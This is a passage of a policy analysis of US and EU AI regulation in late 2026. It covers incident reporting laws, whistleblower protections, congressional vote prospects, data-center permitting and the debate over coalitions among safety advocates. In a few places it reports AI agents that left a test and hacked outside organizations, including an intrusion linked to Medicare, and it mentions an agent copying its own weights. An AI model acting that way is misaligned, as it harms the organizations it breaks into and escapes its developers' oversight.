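None of these deadlines would have made OpenAI notice the intrusion sooner, because every deadline in the table starts when the developer finds out. OpenAI took at least 44 days to notice. Slow detection is common. A letter from Rep. Casar's office points out that Anthropic took months to detect three cases where its models left a test and hacked another organization. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a September 2026 letter in which ten House members noted that OpenAI didn't know about the Hugging Face break-in for roughly a week. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify critical incidents, but it sets no minimum standard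 for monitoring. A law could set one, for example by requiring developers to review their agents' outside connections every week.

Neither state law requires a developer to tell an organization that the developer's model entered its system. If the files contained personal information and serious harm was likely, Australia's privacy law generally makes the body that held the data responsible for notifying people, but that body can't do so if it doesn't know about the intrusion.

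### Harms below the thresholds

SB 53 would also leave out much of what people complain about. Adam Raine's parents blame ChatGPT for their son's suicide, but OpenAI hadn't lost control of its model in the usual sense, so his death would probably not be a critical safety incident. An unsupervised cyberattack that did $900 million of damage would fall below the threshold too, if nobody got hurt and the model didn't deceive its developer. The public may file reports in both states, but only about incidents that meet the same definition, and the offices don't have to read the reports.

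Under the European rules, a suicide could be a reportable incident if the model directly or indirectly led to it, and the code explicitly includes harm to mental health. But the AI Office doesn't have to publish the report, so other families might not hear of it.

A separate California law, SB 243, also from 2025, covers this kind of harm. From July 2027, it requires companies that offer companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the figures online. These figures won't show how many users came to harm, and a company that refers people more readily could look worse than a careless one. Parents will still learn more from them than they can learn about a loss of control at a frontier developer.

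Some secrecy about catastrophic risk is reasonable, because a detailed account of how an AI agent got into a power company's systems could help someone else do it. That supports delaying some details until the weakness is fixed, but it is a much weaker reason to permanently withhold the developer's name and the date of the incident.

### Near misses and missing reports

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach instructions for an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

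The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend them. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected the reports since 1976. It removes names and publishes the accounts in a database. It now receives around 100,000 reports a year. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a penalty, unless an accident or a crime was involved.

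SB 53 mostly works like a crash-reporting system. The Medicare intrusion resembles the United flight, since another developer might have checked its own agents if it had known about the intrusion. A bill from Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, is closer to the aviation model. Crowell & Moring describes it as a way to voluntarily report and track AI flaws. But only a few companies build frontier models, so removing names from reports would often fail to hide who submitted them. These companies also compete more directly over their safety reputations than pilots do.

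Collecting reports of near misses isn't enough either. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and a commercial plane had come close to each other there. On 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The aviation agency already had the records, but nobody had acted on the pattern. A state office with a few staff could also fail to act on a pattern in its confidential AI reports.

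Ransomware provides rare evidence of how many incidents go unreported. In 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the network of Hive, a criminal group that locked victims' computers and demanded payment, and could see whom it had attacked. Only about 20% of the victims had reported the crime to law enforcement. If AI developers reported at the same rate, a regulator would miss four of every five incidents. A legal duty to report should raise the reporting rate, but only if someone can catch companies that stay silent. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

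Fear of lawsuits is one reason companies don't disclose incidents, and the White House task force discussed limiting liability for that reason in November. Congress chose a narrower protection in its 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The law requires companies to report within 72 hours and bars courts from admitting the reports as evidence, but victims can still sue and obtain the company's other records. A similar rule for AI would make developers somewhat less afraid to report incidents, while the risk of being sued would still give them a reason to take care.

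### Would tiers work?

Drug makers already report minor and serious harms through one system. A company must tell the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days about a serious reaction that the drug's label doesn't mention, and it reports most other reactions in periodic batches. The agency puts the reports in a searchable public database, where a cluster of minor complaints can reveal a larger problem.

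For AI, the lowest tier would have to be counts. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, far too many for individual reports. Companies could publish quarterly totals by type of harm and age group, using a common method so that people could compare products.

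Each death or serious injury plausibly linked to a model would need its own report within about two weeks, much as in Europe. Failures of control that hurt nobody, such as the Medicare intrusion, would have a shorter reporting deadline. They would also require immediate notice to the affected organization and a public account once the weakness was fixed. The 24-hour rule would still apply to imminent dangers to life.

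One law with tiers like these could both inform the public and warn of catastrophe. The two groups of incidents would still need different staff, since an expert on adolescent suicide can't judge whether an agent tried to copy its own weights. A single law would save effort by letting them share legal powers, record-keeping rules and inspections. New York could build part of this without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets its office consider further reporting and publication requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency".

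No tier would suit electricity bills, because a price that rises a little every month isn't an incident. Regular statistics would fit better. Crowell & Moring report that a July 2026 bill from Senator Warner would require data centers to disclose their energy use, water use and emissions.

### Reporting layoffs

Job loss could also call for regular statistics. In November 2025 Senators Hawley and Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off because AI replaced or automated the work, how many jobs they had left unfilled for that reason, and how many people they had hired or retrained because of AI. The department would publish the results. Counting unfilled jobs matters because layoff figures would miss graduates who were never hired.

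The bill relies on companies to decide which job losses were "substantially due" to AI. Suppose an insurer starts using a model to process claims in January, loses some customers in the spring and dismisses 60 claims clerks in June. Its finance director could attribute the dismissals to the lost customers, while its head of operations could attribute them to the model, because the office needed those clerks before it was introduced. Both accounts may be honest. The company will probably report whichever suits it, and an official would struggle to prove it wrong.

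New York's experience supports this doubt. In March 2025 the state began asking employers that file notices of mass layoffs whether technology or automation was a cause. Nearly a year later, the press reported that none of the employers that had filed, including Amazon, had said yes. Amazon's chief executive had told staff in June 2025 that AI would shrink the corporate workforce, but he attributed the company's 14,000 corporate job cuts that October to its culture.

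Reporting facts that outsiders can check would be more useful than reporting the causes of job losses. An insurer could report how many claims clerks it employed, how many claims each one handled and whether it used a model for that work. Economists could then check whether clerks' jobs were disappearing faster at insurers that adopted such models than at those that didn't. They would learn almost nothing about catastrophic risk, because a model's effect on jobs is a poor guide to whether it could help someone make a weapon.

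### Protecting people who speak up

Employees can disclose what their company missed or decided not to report. In May 2024 journalists revealed that departing OpenAI staff had signed agreements never to criticize the company, and that anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose vested shares. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it wouldn't enforce them.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make or enforce contracts that would stop covered employees from disclosing certain dangers. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to address the problem if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported monthly updates and share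 disclosures with directors every quarter. In court, an employee must show that speaking up contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who found evidence of an escaped agent would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper. The first version of New York's RAISE Act barred retaliation against employees, according to National Law Review, but the final text doesn't, so staff there depend on the state's general law.

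These protections cover little besides catastrophic risk. SB 53 may not protect someone at a chatbot company who knows that executives ignored warnings about teenage users, or a manager who knows that an employer gave false reasons for its layoffs. A broader statute could protect them as well as people who report catastrophic risks, because they all need a safe recipient for their reports, a ban on retaliation and a fair burden of proof. Representative-elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, has put AI whistleblower protection on his agenda for the new Congress, according to Crowell & Moring.

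### The 48-hour request

Some members of Congress have already asked companies to report without waiting for a law. On October 28, 2026, senior House Democrats wrote to five leading AI developers, asking them to tell Congress within 48 hours about safety incidents and cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The 48 hours run from detection, according to National Law Review. Targeted News Service carried announcements of the letter from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, and Frank Pallone of the Energy and Commerce Committee.

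Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare intrusion sometime between August 3 and September 2, depending on when it found out. The request is broader than either state law because it covers misalignment even when no one is hurt. The public might also learn more, because members of Congress could publish what they received. But a company that expected publication would have a reason to write less.

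The letter carries no penalty. Its signatories were in the minority when they sent it, but in January Democrats will take control of committees that can issue subpoenas. A subpoena works best when investigators already know roughly what happened, so the committees would still depend on companies or their employees to reveal an intrusion that nobody else had noticed. Lau and colleagues report that a new bipartisan House caucus plans to help assess incidents as they occur, and that Representative Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would expand the act's reporting duties.

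## Which of these measures could be enacted?

A committee chair can ask a company for incident reports on her own authority, but a law that obliges the company to send them needs the approval of both chambers of Congress and usually the president. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Donald Trump, who opposes binding rules on AI, can veto bills until January 2029. A measure therefore needs either Republican support or inclusion in a bill that Trump can't easily veto.

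### The votes in the new Congress

A united Democratic caucus would need four Republican votes to reach the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favor, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC News report republished by The Pulse of NH. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward lighter rules. But Trump does not object to every use of federal power over AI, since his administration made Anthropic suspend its best models in June. He objects to laws that would bind AI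 companies and, in the case of the FRONTIER Act, the government too.

Congress can pass taxes and spending through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Reconciliation excludes provisions whose budget effects are merely incidental, so it would allow an AI tax but not a licensing or liability rule. Trump could still veto the bill.

Lawmakers can also attach a measure to a bill that has to pass, such as the yearly defense authorization. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. In November 2026 the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on exports of AI chips to the new defense bill. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued for leaving the limits out to avoid harming the American chip industry. Measures with a military or security rationale,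 such as a duty to report AI agents that hack other organizations, fit such a bill better than measures without one, such as higher unemployment benefits for claims clerks.

Democrats also disagree among themselves on licensing, company charters, liability and taxation, according to National Law Review. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor has since reported that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer kept the Democratic leadership against Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Without a special panel, the tax, labor, energy, commerce and judiciary committees could each claim part of a law that covered worker benefits, electricity bills, liability and model testing. A delay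 in any one committee could hold up the rest of the law.

### How much AI weighed in the vote

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which more than half of voters called data centers a major factor in their choice. Asked for their top issue, voters in those polls most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy. These results give members of Congress a strong reason to act on data centers and household costs, but much less reason to spend a year on the security of model weights.

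Voters do worry about severe risks when pollsters raise them, but the numbers depend heavily on the wording of the question, since someone can believe a disaster is possible without thinking it likely. In an October poll of Ipsos' KnowledgePanel, a standing survey panel, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, a third of respondents saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, and Guardrails Action, which campaigns for AI rules, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports that 60% to 65% of them agreed AI "could eventually" threaten humanity's survival.

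More people worry about AI hacking than about extinction or job loss. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI breaking into secure computer systems, including majorities in both parties, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs. Because voters already worry about hacking, and it is also one of the main ways AI could cause a catastrophe, a rule about it needs less explaining than a rule about loss of control.

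### The permitting law

Concern about electricity prices has already led to a federal law. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026. The Senate had passed it 62 to 33 in November, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1.

Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* describes the part of the bill that addresses public complaints. That part requires the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power lines, to revise its pricing so that data centers pay their share of the existing grid and the extra costs of serving them. TechRadar's *Is it a perfect bill?* reports that the protections cover sites that need more than 20 megawatts. It also reports that Senate Democrats had earlier blocked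 a bill that relied on voluntary commitments from the companies. The commission still has to write the detailed rules, so nobody yet knows how much households will save.

Christy Goldfuss of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimates that data-center costs and power lines take up about a quarter of the act (WBJB, *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk*, 2026). Most of the rest speeds up construction. Opponents of a project used to have five years to sue. They now have 150 days and must have taken part in the formal comment process, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). The Contrarian's *BAAJA Is About to Become Law. How Bad Is It?* reports that data centers that build their own power plants, usually gas-fired, get a fast track. The act regulates buildings,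 power lines and permits, and a developer can meet all its requirements without testing an AI model.

Fifteen Democratic senators, including Schumer, supported the bill, and 30 opposed it. In the House, 46 Democrats voted for it and 165 against (Mother Jones, *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill*, 2026). Many opponents wanted to wait until January and negotiate from a stronger position. Some supporters feared that waiting would mean no deal before 2029.

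Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told NPR that the bill passed partly because oil companies and wind developers each expected easier rules to help their own projects. Labor unions wanted the construction jobs. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, also supported the bill, although its members will have to pay more for the grid. A company spending billions on a campus may gain more from a faster permit than it loses in grid costs. Mother Jones reports that the major AI companies avoided public statements about the bill, while NPR reports that many large technology companies supported it.

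According to Townhall's *Huge Legacy Piece for Trump* (2026), the leaders of the New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats, could then tell voters that the bill contained "the toughest restrictions on data centers". The sponsors did not need the votes of people worried about catastrophic risk, so they had no reason to offer those people anything.

The law may even work slightly against those people. If a shortage of power is limiting the growth of computing, quicker permits will bring larger training runs sooner. The law also weakens the case for a national construction halt, because lawmakers who wanted one mainly because of electricity bills can now point to a federal rule.

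### Pre-emption as the industry's price

Technology companies have had one strong reason to accept federal safety rules, which is that a federal law can pre-empt (override) state laws. A company that must follow different rules in California, New York and Illinois might gladly accept a federal audit if those rules disappeared in return.

Early attempts to preempt state AI laws offered the states little in exchange. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. That December, an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. A White House framework and a proposed agency statement followed, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the three is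 a statute. Pressure can still work without a statute. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker version before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI.

The June 2026 proposal by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan went further toward an exchange, combining federal duties with three years of pre-emption of state laws (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The FRONTIER Act grew out of that proposal, and on November 19 Trahan suggested turning even the act's limited pre-emption into a federal floor that states could exceed.

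If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gave them 72 hours, a federal ceiling would replace New York's deadline with the longer one. A federal floor would leave the 72-hour deadline in place, and national developers would still have to meet it. Developers would gain much less from a floor, as would Republicans who want one national rule. Even a floor can cause disputes. If a state had a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident, a court would have to decide whether its law was more protective.

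The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's own growth forecast. The burden of tracking state law is easier to document. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

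Schruers debated the question on December 1 with Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, after which courts could settle direct conflicts in the usual way. Fiefia objected even to a temporary ban, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

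Congress now looks unlikely to grant the broad pre-emption of state AI laws that the industry wants in return for its support. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects no such pre-emption. It notes that Senator Cantwell, in line to chair the committee that handles much AI legislation, opposes overriding state laws, and that 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September to protect those laws. A narrower exchange is still possible, in which Congress would pre-empt state rules on catastrophic risk alone, as the FRONTIER Act would, and leave state laws on children and fraud in place.

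### What developers want and what they spend

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Anthropic has drafted its own bill. Neither company was asking for the strictest proposal available.

Twenty days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump has called it a "constitution" under which the companies police themselves. The audits resemble those in the licensing bills, but the accord has no legal force, so a company that dropped them would face only embarrassment. The accord might still affect legislation by letting Trump argue that the companies have already agreed to what a law would require.

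Political committees with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $55 million on the 2026 elections by early October, supporting candidates of both parties, according to Common Dreams. The committees have different policy goals. Leading the Future, whose founding backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants a single national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws. Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic in February, supports candidates who favor safety rules.

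The money may have hurt some of the candidates it was meant to help. In the poll for Guardrails Action, about three-quarters of voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by such committees. People often tell pollsters that campaign money puts them off but still vote for their party, so the true effect is probably smaller.

Companies have responded with concessions on data centers. Meta announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in towns that host its sites, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Google and Meta officials told AP that they were trying to be more open with communities.

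### Support for each measure

The table lists the main sponsors, with R for Republican, D for Democrat and I for independent. The last column is a judgment of whether a federal law could be enacted before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

| Measure | Main sponsors in Congress | Already in force somewhere | Federal prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI taxes | Wyden, Warner, Casar (D); Moreno, Hawley (R) on incentives | Virginia's electricity surtax | Fair for ending tax breaks, poor for new taxes |
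| Construction halt | Sanders (I), Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Local halts in many places | Very poor |
| Liability | Durbin, Murphy, Trahan (D); Hawley (R) | California, in part | Fair for child safety or hacking, poor for a general rule |
| Licensing | Trahan, Blumenthal, Jayapal (D); Obernolte, Hawley (R) | State audit rules, but no training license | Poor, though better for audits |
| Incident reports | Cantwell, Trahan (D); Obernolte (R) | California and the European Union, with New York to follow in January | Best of the five |

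*What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (CSAIP, 2026) reports the most careful poll on taxes. CSAIP, a group that develops policies for sharing the gains from AI, tested 79 economic ideas with the polling firm Blue Rose Research. Respondents read short arguments for and against each idea and then had to choose a side. Sixty-one ideas still had more supporters than opponents. Job retraining and other labor policies did better than taxes, which suggests that voters like what the taxes would fund more than the taxes themselves. Even so, 69% of people in a July survey supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

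The tax proposals with the best chance are much less ambitious than that. Akin finds that members of both parties want to exclude data centers from existing tax breaks. Hawley would deny them the tax relief that investors get in opportunity zones. A bill from Representative Kristen McDonald Rivet, a Michigan Democrat, would deny sites above 50 megawatts both that relief and bonus depreciation, and it has 32 Democratic cosponsors. Congress also needs revenue, with a federal deficit of $2.0 trillion.

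Ending bonus depreciation would mean undoing part of a tax law that Republicans are proud of. While praising the permitting bill, Speaker Mike Johnson credited the tax law with attracting hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Trump is less predictable. After the Senate vote he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centers abroad, though AP reports that he gave no details and hadn't yet told his own officials. Such a tax would reduce the leakage that weakens domestic AI taxes, but its purpose would be to bring construction home. A budget deal that removes some tax breaks is the most likely outcome, and none of the revenue would have to go to displaced workers unless Congress earmarked it for them.

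About two-thirds of respondents in October's ABC poll opposed building new data centers in the United States, and even more opposed building one in their own community. In June the polling firm Echelon Insights found that only 27% of voters would support one locally, fewer than for any other project it tested, including a nuclear power plant. But people who oppose new construction may not support a federal halt, and the unions that welcomed the permitting law would lose work under one. Both chambers of Congress have just voted to speed up construction, and Trump tells communities to make data centers pay, "but don't shut them off". A halt is very unlikely to attract enough Republican votes to end a filibuster, let alone override a veto.

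The October survey cited by National Law Review, in which 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, did not cover who should pay when a model does harm. Support for liability is easier to see among organizations. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for liability rules, mandatory incident reports and government power to stop the release of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. Developers oppose liability rules, and the president's task force has discussed limiting liability. According to National Law Review, children's online safety and chip exports have the best odds of any AI legislation, so a liability rule for chatbots that harm children could pass as part of a child-safety law. Hawley and Murphy's hacking bill could also pass because it addresses the fear that most voters share.

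Licensing has broad support when pollsters describe it loosely. Gallup asked about 3,100 adults in spring 2025 to choose between keeping safety rules and developing AI quickly, and 80% wanted the rules even if they slowed development. But few voters have a view on whether licensing should start at 10^26 training operations, and opponents can describe the same bill as a new federal bureaucracy. National Law Review considers the Senate's 60-vote rule an advantage for bipartisan bills like the FRONTIER Act. Trahan could lose that advantage with her rewrite, which Obernolte has not accepted. WilmerHale says a prominent AI-enabled cyberattack could make lawmakers willing to consider more sweeping bills. Without such an attack, Trump is unlikely to sign a law that lets regulators refuse permission to train a model.

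Incident reporting has the best chance of being enacted. Frontier developers already have to report to California, so a federal duty would add little to their costs. The idea also appeals to some conservatives, such as Fiefia in Utah, who plans to reintroduce a bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers. The rule would fit in a defense bill, and Trump's task force wants companies to share more about cyberattacks. The main danger is that the administration could demand immunity from lawsuits in exchange. A law passed on security grounds would also probably leave out suicides and other harm to users.

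### Where states can act alone

States can act without Trump's signature, and the election gave Democrats 30 of the 50 governorships. Governors of either party can act on data centers without Congress. In 2025, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania boasted about a $20 billion Amazon investment in his state. In 2026, facing an opponent who campaigned on halting data centers, he signed an executive order with strict new requirements on energy costs, the environment and local consent.

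State regulators set household electricity rates, and state legislatures can tax data centers, pause their construction or regulate companion chatbots. State courts decide most injury claims. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though Schruers's association had asked for a veto.

Attorneys general can move faster still, because they enforce existing consumer-protection laws. Democrats will hold 29 of these offices, according to WilmerHale, after winning five from Republicans. Texas's attorney general-elect, Nathan Johnson, has promised a 30-day search for gaps in the state's consumer, competition and employment laws. His counterparts in other states have mostly promised to act on prices and deceptive marketing, which are common public complaints.

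States have far less power over catastrophic risk. California can impose duties on the developers based there, and New York can regulate models offered to its residents, but no state can control chip exports, negotiate with China or stop a training run in another state. A federal law could also override state laws. Fiefia would accept having states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while Washington handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That division matches what each level of government can do, but Congress would have to pass the least popular measures without the popular ones.

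## When does combining the two aims weaken one of them?

Under Fiefia's division of labor, Congress would consider rules on catastrophic risk without the popular provisions that might help them pass. Campaigners who want those rules disagree about how much this would hurt their chances. Some think safety provisions can pass only alongside help with jobs, children and electricity bills. Others expect the popular provisions to displace the safety provisions.

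### The case against a popular movement

Most people who want AI regulation have reasons other than a fear of extinction. Leicht's *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) concludes that a mass movement for AI safety would have to recruit through those other concerns, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of technology companies. Because these concerns are easier to explain and win more votes, they would soon determine the movement's demands.

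He also thinks AI safety suits a mass movement badly because its demands keep changing. A movement that had formed around a limit on training runs above 10^25 operations would now be stuck with a number he considers unworkable. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and keep their followers, because everyone can count road deaths. Followers of an AI safety movement couldn't measure a fall in extinction risk that way, so they might mistake a sensible change of demand for a betrayal.

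Leicht also worries about credibility. The former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Senator Blackburn led the public opposition to the ban on state AI laws, and when the Senate rejected the ban in 2025, senators believed that this opposition reflected real public feeling. If safety donors had organized the opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as a paid campaign. Experts would lose credibility too, since few outsiders can tell a careful policy group from protesters who share its donors. Leicht accepts research showing that radical activists can help moderates, but only when the public sees the two as separate.

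In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht describes how a weak partner loses out late in a negotiation. He expects that Leading the Future, an industry-backed committee, could not stop a popular child-safety bill but could get a frontier-safety clause removed from it. Child-safety and labor groups might then stop inviting safety groups to meetings, to avoid attracting the industry's lobbyists. Leicht would rather rely on narrow groups with their own constituency, such as the youth organization Encode, and settle frontier rules quietly with the industry. In *Seductive Salience* (2026), he admits that this would delay the public's say and that the democratic objection to it troubles him.

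### The case for allies

Alex McCoy, who organizes the left for the campaign group Humans First, gives the opposite advice in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. He says Congress will eventually legislate on AI, and the organized groups that turn up will shape the result. He thinks good arguments alone can't match the industry's money, and that AI safety will stay weaker than the industry "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together".

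On this view, campaigners against existential risk have little to lose by also taking up public complaints. Transformer cites a Seismic Foundation survey in which existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, says his main concern is extinction but that campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination", through parents and people living near data centers. He tells colleagues who refuse that they are already stuck. McCoy adds that job loss, surveillance and harm to children have a common cause, which he sees as a few executives and investors who answer to nobody.

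Some events support Leicht's fear about credibility. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction risk and posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues instead that organizing gives angry people something better to do, and points out that decades of climate activism haven't led to the violence one might have feared.

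Much of this dispute depends on what an ally does in the last week of negotiations. Suppose a union values a bill for displaced workers at 100 points. The bill has a 40% chance of passing with a clause on frontier testing and a 60% chance without it. Dropping the clause raises the bill's expected value to the union from 40 to 60 points. The union will defend the clause only if safety groups can offer something worth more than 20 points, such as votes or money for the union's next bill. Leicht thinks they have too little to offer, and that their share of any coalition will shrink as unions and parents' groups take up AI. McCoy has to answer that they can earn the favor by campaigning for the union first. His case is stronger when the safety clause also protects the union's members, because the union then loses something by dropping it.

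### Five ways to lose an aim

Legislators may pass the popular measures, which could reduce public pressure for those aimed at catastrophic risk. Leicht, in *AI & Child Safety*, expects this from child-safety law, because developers can offer age checks and parental controls that satisfy the public without changing how they build models. California came close to his prediction in October 2025. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* reports that the first version of the bill AB 1064 would have required safety audits of AI products. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, which lobbied for the bill, thinks such testing could also help catch far more serious dangers. Legislators weakened the bill, and Newsom vetoed it because it might amount to a ban on minors using chatbots. On the same day, he signed SB 243, the law on crisis referrals by companion chatbots.

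Federal politics shows a similar trade. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes Trump embracing some regulation by March 2026 on the issues that most upset the public, including child safety and electricity rates. The national framework that the White House released that month focused on overriding state AI laws, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. The permitting act that followed in December addressed electricity bills but not AI models.

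A rule may also cover only the products that people see. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview from the summer of 2026, Leicht says that people worried about the labor market would be content to stop AI agents from spreading through offices. Developers could then shift their computing power to building better models for internal use. Politicians sympathetic to the safety cause can make this mistake too. Senator Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction from AI, in February 2026, but the halt he announced a month later would require federal approval only for AI products.

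Officials can make the same kind of mistake by building policy around the latest threat to frighten them. Leicht says the administration built its approach around hacking because Mythos Preview was good at it. Giving defenders early access to such a model makes sense, since they can fix the flaws it finds before criminals get the model. Early access to a model that designs new pathogens would help far less, because nobody can stockpile vaccines against every pathogen it could design.

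The cause can become associated with one party, as climate policy did. In 2003 a bill by Senators John McCain and Joe Lieberman to cap greenhouse gases won 43 votes in the Senate, some of them Republican, and McCain still supported a cap when he ran for president in 2008. A much broader bill passed the House in 2009 with only eight Republican votes, and the Senate never voted on it. The recession and industry spending also hurt that bill, so its breadth was at most part of the reason it failed.

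AI has not followed that path so far. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) finds both progressives and Trump supporters fighting data centers. Leicht, in *The Devil You Know* (2025), explains that Trump's technology advisers attack concerns about frontier risk but mostly leave alone concerns about jobs and mental health, which powerful Republicans share. This supports McCoy's argument, since safety would be harder to attack if it were combined with those concerns. But the choice of partner matters, because a halt sponsored by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez gives Republicans an easy reason to refuse. Progressives are not dependable partners either. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* (2026) describes primaries in North Carolina and California that set them against safety advocates.

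A law can have so many conditions that officials can't carry it out. The commentator Nat Purser, quoted in Transformer, called the Moratorium Act a "progressive policy grab bag", but no agency has had to try carrying it out. The European Union's AI Act is a better test because it covers both everyday uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and the most capable general-purpose models. The everyday rules needed technical standards and national regulators that weren't ready, and in 2026 the Union postponed most of these rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models, the part of the law aimed at catastrophic risk, have their own chapter and their own enforcer, and they began on schedule in August 2025.

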